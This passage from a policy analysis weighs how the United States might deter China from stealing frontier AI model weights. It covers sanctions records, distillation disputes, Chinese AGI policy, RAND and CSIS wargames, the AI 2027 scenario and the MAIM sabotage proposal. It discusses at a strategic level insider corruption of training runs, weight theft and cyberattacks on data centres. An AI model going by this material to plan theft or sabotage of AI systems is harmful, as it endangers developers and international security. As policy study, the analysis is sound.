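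In June 2026, China banned exports of goods with military uses to ten American entities (Hsiao, 2026, *China places 10 US entities on export control list, restricts dual-use exports*). The ban came five days after the news that Washington had withheld DeepSeek's listing, but with no stated link between the two. Washington has little to fear from a mostly symbolic list, so it probably held back because of the minerals.

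Some of the harm would fall more directly on American companies. Many use Chinese models because the models are cheap and good enough for the work. China's commerce ministry says nearly 200 US start-ups have asked their government not to cut off access (China Daily, *US warned over AI sanctions threat*, 2026). Just Security expects little disruption for American users if a Chinese company is put on the Entity List, but blocking sanctions would stop them from paying for access to that company's models. In July Axios reported that the administration was considering a complete ban on Chinese open-weight models, but officials soon distanced themselves from the idea.

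This last obstacle would matter less if the culprit were an intelligence service, which has no American customers. But it also has few assets in America to freeze, so Washington would have to look for someone else to punish, probably Chinese companies that do have American customers.

### Beijing's replies

The Chinese government denies that its companies' success depends on theft. In July the commerce ministry called Bessent's threat "AI hegemony" and said the accusations had no factual or legal basis. It argued that Chinese models came out around the same time as leading American ones, and that American companies distil Chinese models too. In October, responding to the sanctions in the Ding case, it said China's AI had "nothing to do with" stealing trade secrets.

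The argument from release dates is weak, because a company that can redirect its distillation to a new American model within a day could release its own model soon afterwards. The ministry's point that distillation is common is stronger. Deccan Chronicle notes that distillation isn't illegal in itself and that developers routinely use it on their own models. The American complaint is about the fraudulent accounts and the broken terms of service.

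In both replies, China's commerce ministry threatened to take necessary measures. After the ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies, it also accused Washington of ignoring what the two presidents had agreed, according to Zhang (2026), in *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*. The ministry didn't specify the measures in either reply, which leaves Beijing free to do nothing but also means American officials have to allow for the worst.

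Critics in the United States instead point out that American developers trained their own models on material scraped from the internet, often against its creators' wishes and perhaps in breach of websites' terms. Elon Musk, who owns a rival developer, responded to Anthropic's disclosure by calling the company "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale".

Just Security gives two main answers to the charge of hypocrisy. First, the Chinese companies used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around restrictions, whereas authors who object to scraping can sue the American developers in American courts. Second, Washington wants to keep these abilities away from the Chinese military, whether or not Anthropic behaved well. The second answer explains why the United States might act, but it won't persuade a government that sees the dispute as commercial. Sanctions work better when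 several countries join, so the charge could reduce the penalty even if it is unfair.

It would have much less force if somebody stole weights. Breaking into a company's servers to copy its main product is not accepted anywhere in the industry, and allies would find the theft easier to condemn.

### The chance and size of punishment

The table gives the time from the start of the conduct in each case to an American penalty for it. Where the start is unknown, the time runs from the first known sign of the case.

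| Accused | Start or first known sign | Penalty by early December 2026 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding's company and its backers | Ding begins copying, May 2022 | Blocking sanctions, October 2026 | 53 months |
| Megaspeed (chip smuggling) | Investigation opens, 2024 | Entity List, November 2026 | About 2 years or more |
| DeepSeek (distillation) | Microsoft sees suspicious activity, 2024 | None | About 2 years or more so far |
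| Moonshot and MiniMax (distillation) | Anthropic names them, February 2026 | None | Over 9 months so far |

Judging by this record, any formal penalty would probably arrive long after a seven-month lead had gone. Suppliers can act faster. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) reports that investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. The government took another 17 months to blacklist the company. After a weight theft, a quiet request to chip sellers and cloud companies might do more in the first weeks than an official announcement.

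The chance of punishment is harder to estimate than the delay. Three companies have escaped penalties for distillation, but they are not independent cases, because the same concern about relations with Beijing probably protected all of them. If the truce broke down, all three might face sanctions in the same week. The chance of punishment therefore seems to depend at least as much on relations with Beijing as on the evidence.

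This makes deterrence difficult. Washington is reluctant to act while relations are good and China has a lot to lose. It is more willing to act when relations are bad, but by then China expects most of the harm anyway. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of punishment is 10% during a truce and the additional penalty is $30 billion, while in a hostile period the chance is 60% and the additional penalty is $5 billion. The expected penalty is $3 billion in both cases, slightly less than the $3.4 billion expected gain in the first worked example.

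No US government action in these cases has imposed losses close to those sums. The government has sent one engineer to prison for a year, frozen the American assets of a start-up and its investors, and stopped federal offices from using DeepSeek. It has not penalised any Chinese ministry or intelligence service for taking AI technology.

A government would still be unwise to expect the same mild treatment for stealing a frontier model. The evidence that distillation did much harm is uncertain, but a full set of weights would clearly be valuable. The legal grounds for sanctions would be stronger, and a president might find it politically impossible to do nothing. Washington showed in 2018 that it can cripple a single company even during a trade dispute, when its blacklisting of Fujian Jinhua stopped the company's memory factory. It might also retaliate secretly, for example by hacking the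 computers that run the stolen model, and such operations would not appear in public records.

But the obstacles that protected DeepSeek would remain. China would still control rare earths, and evidence of a theft might come from intelligence sources that Washington didn't want to reveal.

If the president decided to act, the quickest step might be to publish the listings that the committee approved in 2025. That could be done within days, and it would hurt the listed companies. But DeepSeek, CXMT and the others already know they may be listed for other reasons, so only part of the harm would be an additional penalty for the theft. Most of these companies would also have had nothing to do with the theft.

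## Exercises, scenarios and official statements about a race

Blacklisting DeepSeek or CXMT might deter a government that wants a few months' use of a better model. It would do little to deter one that expects the first country with decisive AI to dominate the rest, because outweighing a gain that large would take a much larger penalty. Official statements and policies give some evidence of which view a government holds. Exercises and scenarios are weaker evidence, but they can suggest what people would choose once they believe the prize is decisive.

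### How Washington describes the race

The American government talks openly about an AI race. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) is titled "Winning the Race" and opens with President Trump calling for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". On its web page about the policy, *AI Action Plan*, the government describes a more ordinary prize, saying that the country with the largest "AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain broad economic and security benefits.

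A country can come second in that contest and remain a great power. It can also recover later, as companies and countries often do in other industries. The word "dominance" suggests a more lasting lead, but the White House doesn't describe a point after which the loser can never catch up.

American intelligence agencies believe China wants to lead the world in AI. As director of national intelligence, Gabbard (2026), in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*, told a House committee in March that China is the most capable competitor in AI and aims to displace the United States as global leader by 2030. The previous year's assessment similarly described a "multifaceted, national-level strategy" to make China the most influential AI power by 2030, according to Defense One (2026).

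That date comes from a 2017 plan in which the Chinese government set itself the goal of becoming the world's "primary AI innovation centre" by 2030, as Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) recounts. The public assessments therefore add little to what China had already announced. Gabbard didn't mention AGI or suggest that China's leaders expect a permanent advantage from coming first.

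Belief in a decisive prize is more common among American developers and some of the analysts around them. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of commissioned papers, starts from the expectation that the race will intensify as AGI gets closer. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate between a believer and a sceptic, cites OpenAI's claim that China is "determined to overtake us by 2030". OpenAI benefits if the claim persuades the government to regulate less or to help the company build data centres.

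### Whether Beijing is racing

The case that China is racing towards AGI rests mainly on Communist Party and government documents. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* traces the goal from the 2017 plan to a research institute that Beijing's city government helped found in 2020, and then to provincial programmes and competitions. In April 2025 President Xi told the Politburo, the party's leadership, that China should "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI.

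The word "decisive" seems to come from the translation, though it would matter a great deal if it were in the original Chinese. Elsewhere in the article, Jamestown translates the same phrase as "gaining the upper hand and securing an advantage", which a government might say about any industry.

The Chinese term for AGI is ambiguous too, because it can also mean general-purpose AI. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian argues that readers could safely assume the weaker meaning in 2017, but not in the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, which lists AGI separately from general-purpose models. The plan tells officials to "explore pathways" towards AGI, but does not tell them to get there first. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning that its leaders are interested in AGI but not convinced that it will soon change everything.

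China's main AI policy is AI Plus, issued in August 2025 by the State Council, the country's cabinet. It aims to spread AI through scientific research, industry, consumer goods and public administration, with milestones in 2027, 2030 and 2035. Jamestown argues that the policy made a practical form of AGI a national target, but none of the passages it quotes mentions AGI. They concern scientific models, AI agents and companies built around AI.

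Jamestown's broader argument is more convincing. A government that wants AI in every factory also wants better models, and the income from those factories can pay for research. Beijing's emphasis on practical uses therefore doesn't prove that it has given up on the frontier. Opinion on this has changed as new models have come out. In September 2025, *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, published in The Wire China, called the idea of an AGI race "powerful, yet misleading". After the release of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 in 2026, another article in The Wire China called it a misconception to infer from Beijing's economic focus that Chinese labs weren't pursuing the frontier.

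Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that Chinese companies compete mainly on efficiency, adoption and physical products such as robots and cars. It also reports that after the United States relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing restricted imports of the chip to protect Chinese chipmakers. A government that expected the race to end within two years would probably have bought every chip it could. Beijing may also have expected Washington to cut off supplies again, as it partly did in November, but preparing for that still implies that it expects the contest to last many years.

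China's open-weight models are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In a November 2026 report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the Republican chairmen of two House committees concluded that China publishes weights as a strategy to make other countries dependent on its technology. That is a plan for winning markets over many years, but it doesn't prove that Beijing thinks frontier models lack military importance, because a country that is behind gives the leader little by publishing its models.

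Chinese scientists also tend to expect a slower route to AGI. American labs expect AI to speed up its own development by writing code and doing research. Qian finds that many leading Chinese researchers think human-level intelligence requires robots that learn by acting in the physical world. Zheng Nanning, the professor who briefed the Politburo session where Xi spoke in April 2025, holds a version of this view. If Xi accepts it, he would expect weights stolen from an American language model to take China only part of the way to AGI, and he would have more reason to care about sanctions that last for years.

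Qian warns against relying on the terms people use for their work. MiniMax, which its Chinese peers regard as a purely commercial company, said in February 2026 that AI was generating 80% of its new code. A state-backed institute in Shanghai reported that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Neither used the American labs' term, "recursive self-improvement", though the institute called its system a "self-evolving closed loop". A stolen model that speeds up research would be useful to both.

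### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi (2026), *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, was the opening speech at the World AI Conference on July 17, 2026. Xi supported AI Plus and open source, and said AI must stay under human control. He objected to putting one country's security above that of others. He said AI development should be a symphony of international cooperation, not "a solo performance by a single country". He did not mention AGI or a race.

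*Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes Xi's speech as a declaration that China intends to dominate the United States in the AI race. The text doesn't support that reading, although Xi was seeking influence. He announced a new AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai and offered developing countries 5,000 training places.

China specialists gave more careful interpretations in DigiChina's *Forum*. Kendra Schaefer, of the consultancy Trivium China, saw the commitment to open source as an opportunity to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. Rebecca Arcesati, of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, noted that Xi's warning about "loss of control" was his first known one specifically about AI. Xiaomeng Lu, of Eurasia Group, thought safety might become one of the few areas where American and Chinese interests overlap.

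Xi was speaking to foreign guests, so the speech is weak evidence of his private views. Taken with China's chip policy and Five-Year Plan, though, it fits a government that wants to lead in AI but hasn't committed to the idea that the first country to reach AGI wins everything. Sanctions and lost chips should still matter to such a government.

The Chinese government could quickly change its mind about AGI. Qian quotes Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, who fears what China might do if it became convinced late that AGI was decisive, because catching up is harder for latecomers. China couldn't build enough chip factories and data centres in a year, but it might be able to steal a model in that time. Theft could therefore look most attractive just after Beijing became convinced.

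China might also steal model weights because it thought the United States believed in a decisive advantage from AI, even if China did not. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* finds that Chinese labs define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. Asia Society thinks this difference from the American debate may cause misunderstandings on both sides. A Chinese official who reads about "unchallenged" American dominance could reasonably want a copy of the best American model as insurance.

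### What players chose in Two Moonshots

RAND has run crisis exercises to study how American officials would react to AGI. It says each exercise simulates a meeting of the senior national security officials who advise the president. When Girven described the series, it had reached 52 two-hour sessions, each using one of nine scenarios. These added up to more than 1,400 player hours, which implies about 13 players per session. The players included policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders.

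*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six sessions. Its Two Moonshots scenario bears most directly on beliefs about a race. Players first learned from intelligence reports that China's leadership had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. They then heard that a leading American company claimed to have already reached AGI and wanted direct government support.

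Players disagreed about how much an AGI lead was worth. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. This judgement also affected how seriously players considered steps that might help American AI but destabilise relations with China. Players who worried more about the dangers of AI itself were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing.

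The result supports the idea that believing in a decisive prize makes people accept more risk. But the players' beliefs were not randomly assigned, and those who already favoured confrontation with China may have been more likely to believe that coming first would be decisive. The scenario also told players that China was racing, a point on which analysts of Chinese policy disagree.

The exercise suggests that American officials who believed in a first-mover advantage would be more willing to carry out a harsh threat. It can't show what Chinese leaders would do, because the players represented Washington. A state thinking of stealing an advanced research model should take this American willingness into account, even if Washington has not punished companies accused of distillation.

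Another RAND scenario, Cyber Surprise, comes closer to theft. Players acting as American officials reportedly favoured acquiring the rival's model or disrupting it. If so, American restraint would need explaining as well as Chinese restraint. An American government that reserved the right to copy a Chinese model would find it harder to persuade allies that stealing weights deserves sanctions.

A separate board game, in which teams play governments and technology companies competing to build advanced AI, raises a similar concern. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game's developers found that the companies usually ended up racing, and that governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military action to stop the leader from deploying its AI. In the games, chip supply disruptions slowed progress without stopping it and made the situation less stable.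 However, players don't face the consequences of the wars they start, and a game about an AI race encourages them to treat the race as more important than anything else.

### Red Kraken and the cost of a cyberattack

CSIS ran its exercise on July 21, 2026, four days after Xi's speech. Members of both parties from two House committees played the American side, and an AI agent called Red Kraken played China. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations.

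The scenario was set in the summer of 2027, with Chinese forces effectively blockading Taiwan. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets, such as ports, railways and logistics software. A side won a target if it had at least three more tokens there than its opponent.

The American team spread its defences widely at first, and Red Kraken concentrated on West Coast ports, disrupting them for three to five days. When the Americans defended the main transport centres, the agent added attacks on logistics software and shippers' IT service providers. In the third move it attacked the data and AI systems used to forecast demand and plan cargo routes. China aimed to gain time while the United States struggled to send forces to Taiwan.

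The exercise didn't involve stealing weights, so it isn't direct evidence of how China would weigh the theft, but it is useful for thinking about sabotage as a punishment. A few days' disruption can matter when a fleet needs to sail, but it would do little to a state that had stolen a model with a seven-month lead. If the lead shrank steadily, losing the first five days would reduce the model's value to the state by about 5%.

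Red Kraken may also be too conservative in predicting what Beijing would do. An agent trained on past operations will tend to repeat them, while a government that believed the prize was decisive might do something it has never done. CSIS, which runs such exercises itself, recommends that Congress fund more of them.

Defense One (2026), which covered the exercise, quotes Representative Michael McCaul as saying that China is three to five months behind, which he considers "not very long". That is at the low end of published estimates, so if McCaul is right, a stolen American model is worth less to China than most of them imply. On the earlier measure, which multiplies the months of lead by how long they last, a four-month lead is worth about a third as much as a seven-month one. But a smaller gap may also make American officials more afraid of losing the race, and they might then respond more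 forcefully to a theft.

### The theft in AI 2027

The best-known description of a state stealing frontier weights is AI 2027, a fictional scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025 as a detailed forecast of one way AI development could go. In it, an American company called OpenBrain builds a model, Agent-2, that triples the speed of the company's research. China has fallen behind because it lacks chips.

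Chinese intelligence officers in the story think they can probably steal OpenBrain's weights only once, so they have to decide whether to take an early model or wait for a better one and risk facing stronger defences. They wait, and steal Agent-2 in early 2027. OpenBrain notices the unusual data transfer and tells the White House.

The American president responds by authorising cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent, the Chinese company that received the model. The attacks do little damage, because China has already moved much of its computing into a heavily protected site with isolated networks. Both countries reposition military forces around Taiwan, and DeepCent works to make Agent-2 run efficiently.

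This deserves only modest weight as a forecast because it is one chain of guesses, each depending on the ones before it. The decision to wait for a model that speeds up research is quite plausible, but it is less obvious that a president would choose cyberattacks over sanctions. A president might well do both, or delay for months as real administrations have.

The story also shows a difficulty with late retaliation. A state that plans to steal a model can first prepare for the response by isolating the computers, stocking up on chips and moving its money out of reach of American banks. Each step lowers the penalty it expects, and the victim may not notice any of them.

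### The proposal to deter by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang base a strategy on sabotage. They propose a balance called mutually assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) summarises MAIM as a balance in which rivals would answer any state's aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI with preventive sabotage. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers hold back because each could destroy the other even after being attacked.

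A country's rivals could start by sabotaging a training run from the inside, then escalate to open cyberattacks and finally to physical attacks on data centres. In theory, no country would then try to win the race outright, because it would expect its rivals to wreck the attempt.

One weakness of the comparison with nuclear weapons is that sabotage has to come before a rival's AI project succeeds, whereas a country can wait to retaliate until it is sure it has suffered a nuclear attack. The saboteur must judge from incomplete intelligence how close its rival is, and could attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. A country that fears sabotage also has reason to hide its work and finish quickly.

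Damage to a data centre is usually temporary as well, because the victim can repair the machines and resume training from a saved copy of the weights. Attacks under MAIM could gain time, but rivals might have to repeat them to keep the balance, risking war each time.

The MAIM proposal mainly concerns a country that is behind and threatens to sabotage the leader's AI projects. That country could also steal the leader's models. An agent inside an American lab who could corrupt a training run might copy the weights instead, which would bring China closer without slowing the United States. Better security would protect American models from theft, but it would also weaken the threat of sabotage on which MAIM depends.

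The United States could reverse the threat and promise to sabotage any computers that run a stolen model. A ban on new chips wouldn't shut those computers down. How much value the sabotage would destroy depends on its timing. The table assumes the same steadily shrinking seven-month lead as before and an attack that stops the model for two months.

| Two months when the model is out of use | Share of its value lost |
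|---|---|
| First and second | 49% |
| Third and fourth | 33% |
| Fifth and sixth | 16% |

Sabotage would be easier against some uses of stolen weights than others. A hacking team could hide 16 chips almost anywhere and keep spare copies of the weights on ordinary drives. A state that wanted to transform its AI research would need thousands of chips, which are harder to hide. Cottier and Bye found and measured one large Chinese site from satellite images. Sabotage would therefore do little about espionage, but it is better suited to disrupting AI research, which might be the decisive use and is where ordinary sanctions look weakest.

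### Whether force is believable

The threat of a secret cyberattack is fairly believable. Such an attack requires little of the attacker, who can deny it, and it directly reduces the thief's advantage. The United States could also carry it out without publishing its evidence. But a secret attack deters only if the thief expects it before stealing, and each attack may use up a way into Chinese systems that the United States would rather save for a war.

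Bombing a Chinese data centre would be a far bigger penalty, but it is much harder to believe that an American president would do it over a private company's stolen file, because China has nuclear weapons and could strike back. To use invented numbers, if the stolen model lowered the United States' chance of winning a $10 trillion prize by one percentage point, the expected loss would be $100 billion. A strike with a 1% risk of starting a $10 trillion war would have the same expected cost, before counting the people it killed, and a nuclear war would cost far more than $10 trillion.

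The threat becomes more believable if the president thinks the theft could decide the race. If ten percentage points were at stake instead of one, the expected loss would be $1 trillion, and some advisers would argue for the strike. But if the Chinese government also thought the theft could decide the race, it would value the model more and accept greater danger to keep it. These beliefs would make punishment more likely but might not make the theft less likely, and both countries might end up worse off than if neither had held them.

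This is a reason to try to reduce the prize rather than increase the penalty. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that an all-out race driven by expectations of an overwhelming first-mover advantage would be dangerous for the United States. It recommends making the US AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, so that the country can avoid disaster whoever reaches AGI first.

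They don't apply the strategy to theft, but if it worked it would also make theft less attractive, because a state gains less from winning the race when its rival can survive coming second. In the earlier example, where the theft improved the thief's chance of winning by one percentage point, halving the $10 trillion prize would cut the break-even penalty from $178 billion to about $95 billion. That is still much larger than any penalty Washington has imposed over AI. Resilience also takes years to build, and the state considering theft would have to believe in it.

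### The response Washington hasn't declared

The United States has not said publicly what it would do if a state stole a frontier model's weights. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a serious gap. Because leading models belong to private companies and the US government has made no clear commitment to defend them, a foreign government may reasonably conclude that the risk of stealing one is acceptable.

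Gekker and colleagues interviewed senior people in AI and security, then held a workshop where 14 participants from industry, government and civil society scored possible priorities. A national strategy to deter theft and sabotage ranked first for importance in both of the study's ranking tables, although it is listed as tenth in the heading of the section on deterrence. It didn't make the top ten for cost-effectiveness, which also accounts for how hard a task is, as judged by seven other experts, and how much others are already doing.

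Fourteen people are too few to represent the field, and people who attend a workshop on AI security are likely to think it deserves more attention. Some of the organisers also work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers. They disclosed that several recommendations could bring Irregular business, but they didn't name the deterrence strategy among them. The ranking is best understood as a small, well-informed group's view that the subject has been neglected, not as evidence that a deterrence strategy would work.

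The proposed strategy has two parts. A detailed, mostly classified policy would guide how officials respond to different kinds of attack. A short public statement would warn other governments without committing the United States to an exact response. Outside researchers could draft principles for a graduated response and work out which legal powers the government already has. Officials would then have to get the White House, the intelligence agencies and the departments of State, Treasury, Commerce and Defense to agree, which is currently no office's job.

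Settling these questions beforehand could save time after a theft. Gekker and colleagues think the United States usually identifies who is behind major cyber operations but finds it harder to produce proof that convinces the public. Officials could decide in advance how confident they need to be before acting, and what they would do if the accused government denied everything. They could also reserve certain penalties for theft, so that a state would lose something by stealing that it would otherwise keep.

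Gekker and colleagues point out that a public warning naming AI models as strategic assets could advertise both their value and their vulnerability. This matters less now that the developers' weak security is public knowledge, and foreign intelligence services hardly need a government statement to know that the models are worth stealing.

The harder choice is how specific a response to threaten. A vague warning leaves the president free to respond as circumstances require, but a thief may assume that Washington will back down, as it did over DeepSeek. A precise warning is more credible, but only until the president fails to carry it out once. Gekker and colleagues give economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences as examples of responses, but these would do least to deter a government that expected the race to end soon. Officials writing the classified policy would have to decide whether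 to include sabotage, and who would have the authority to order it within days of a theft.
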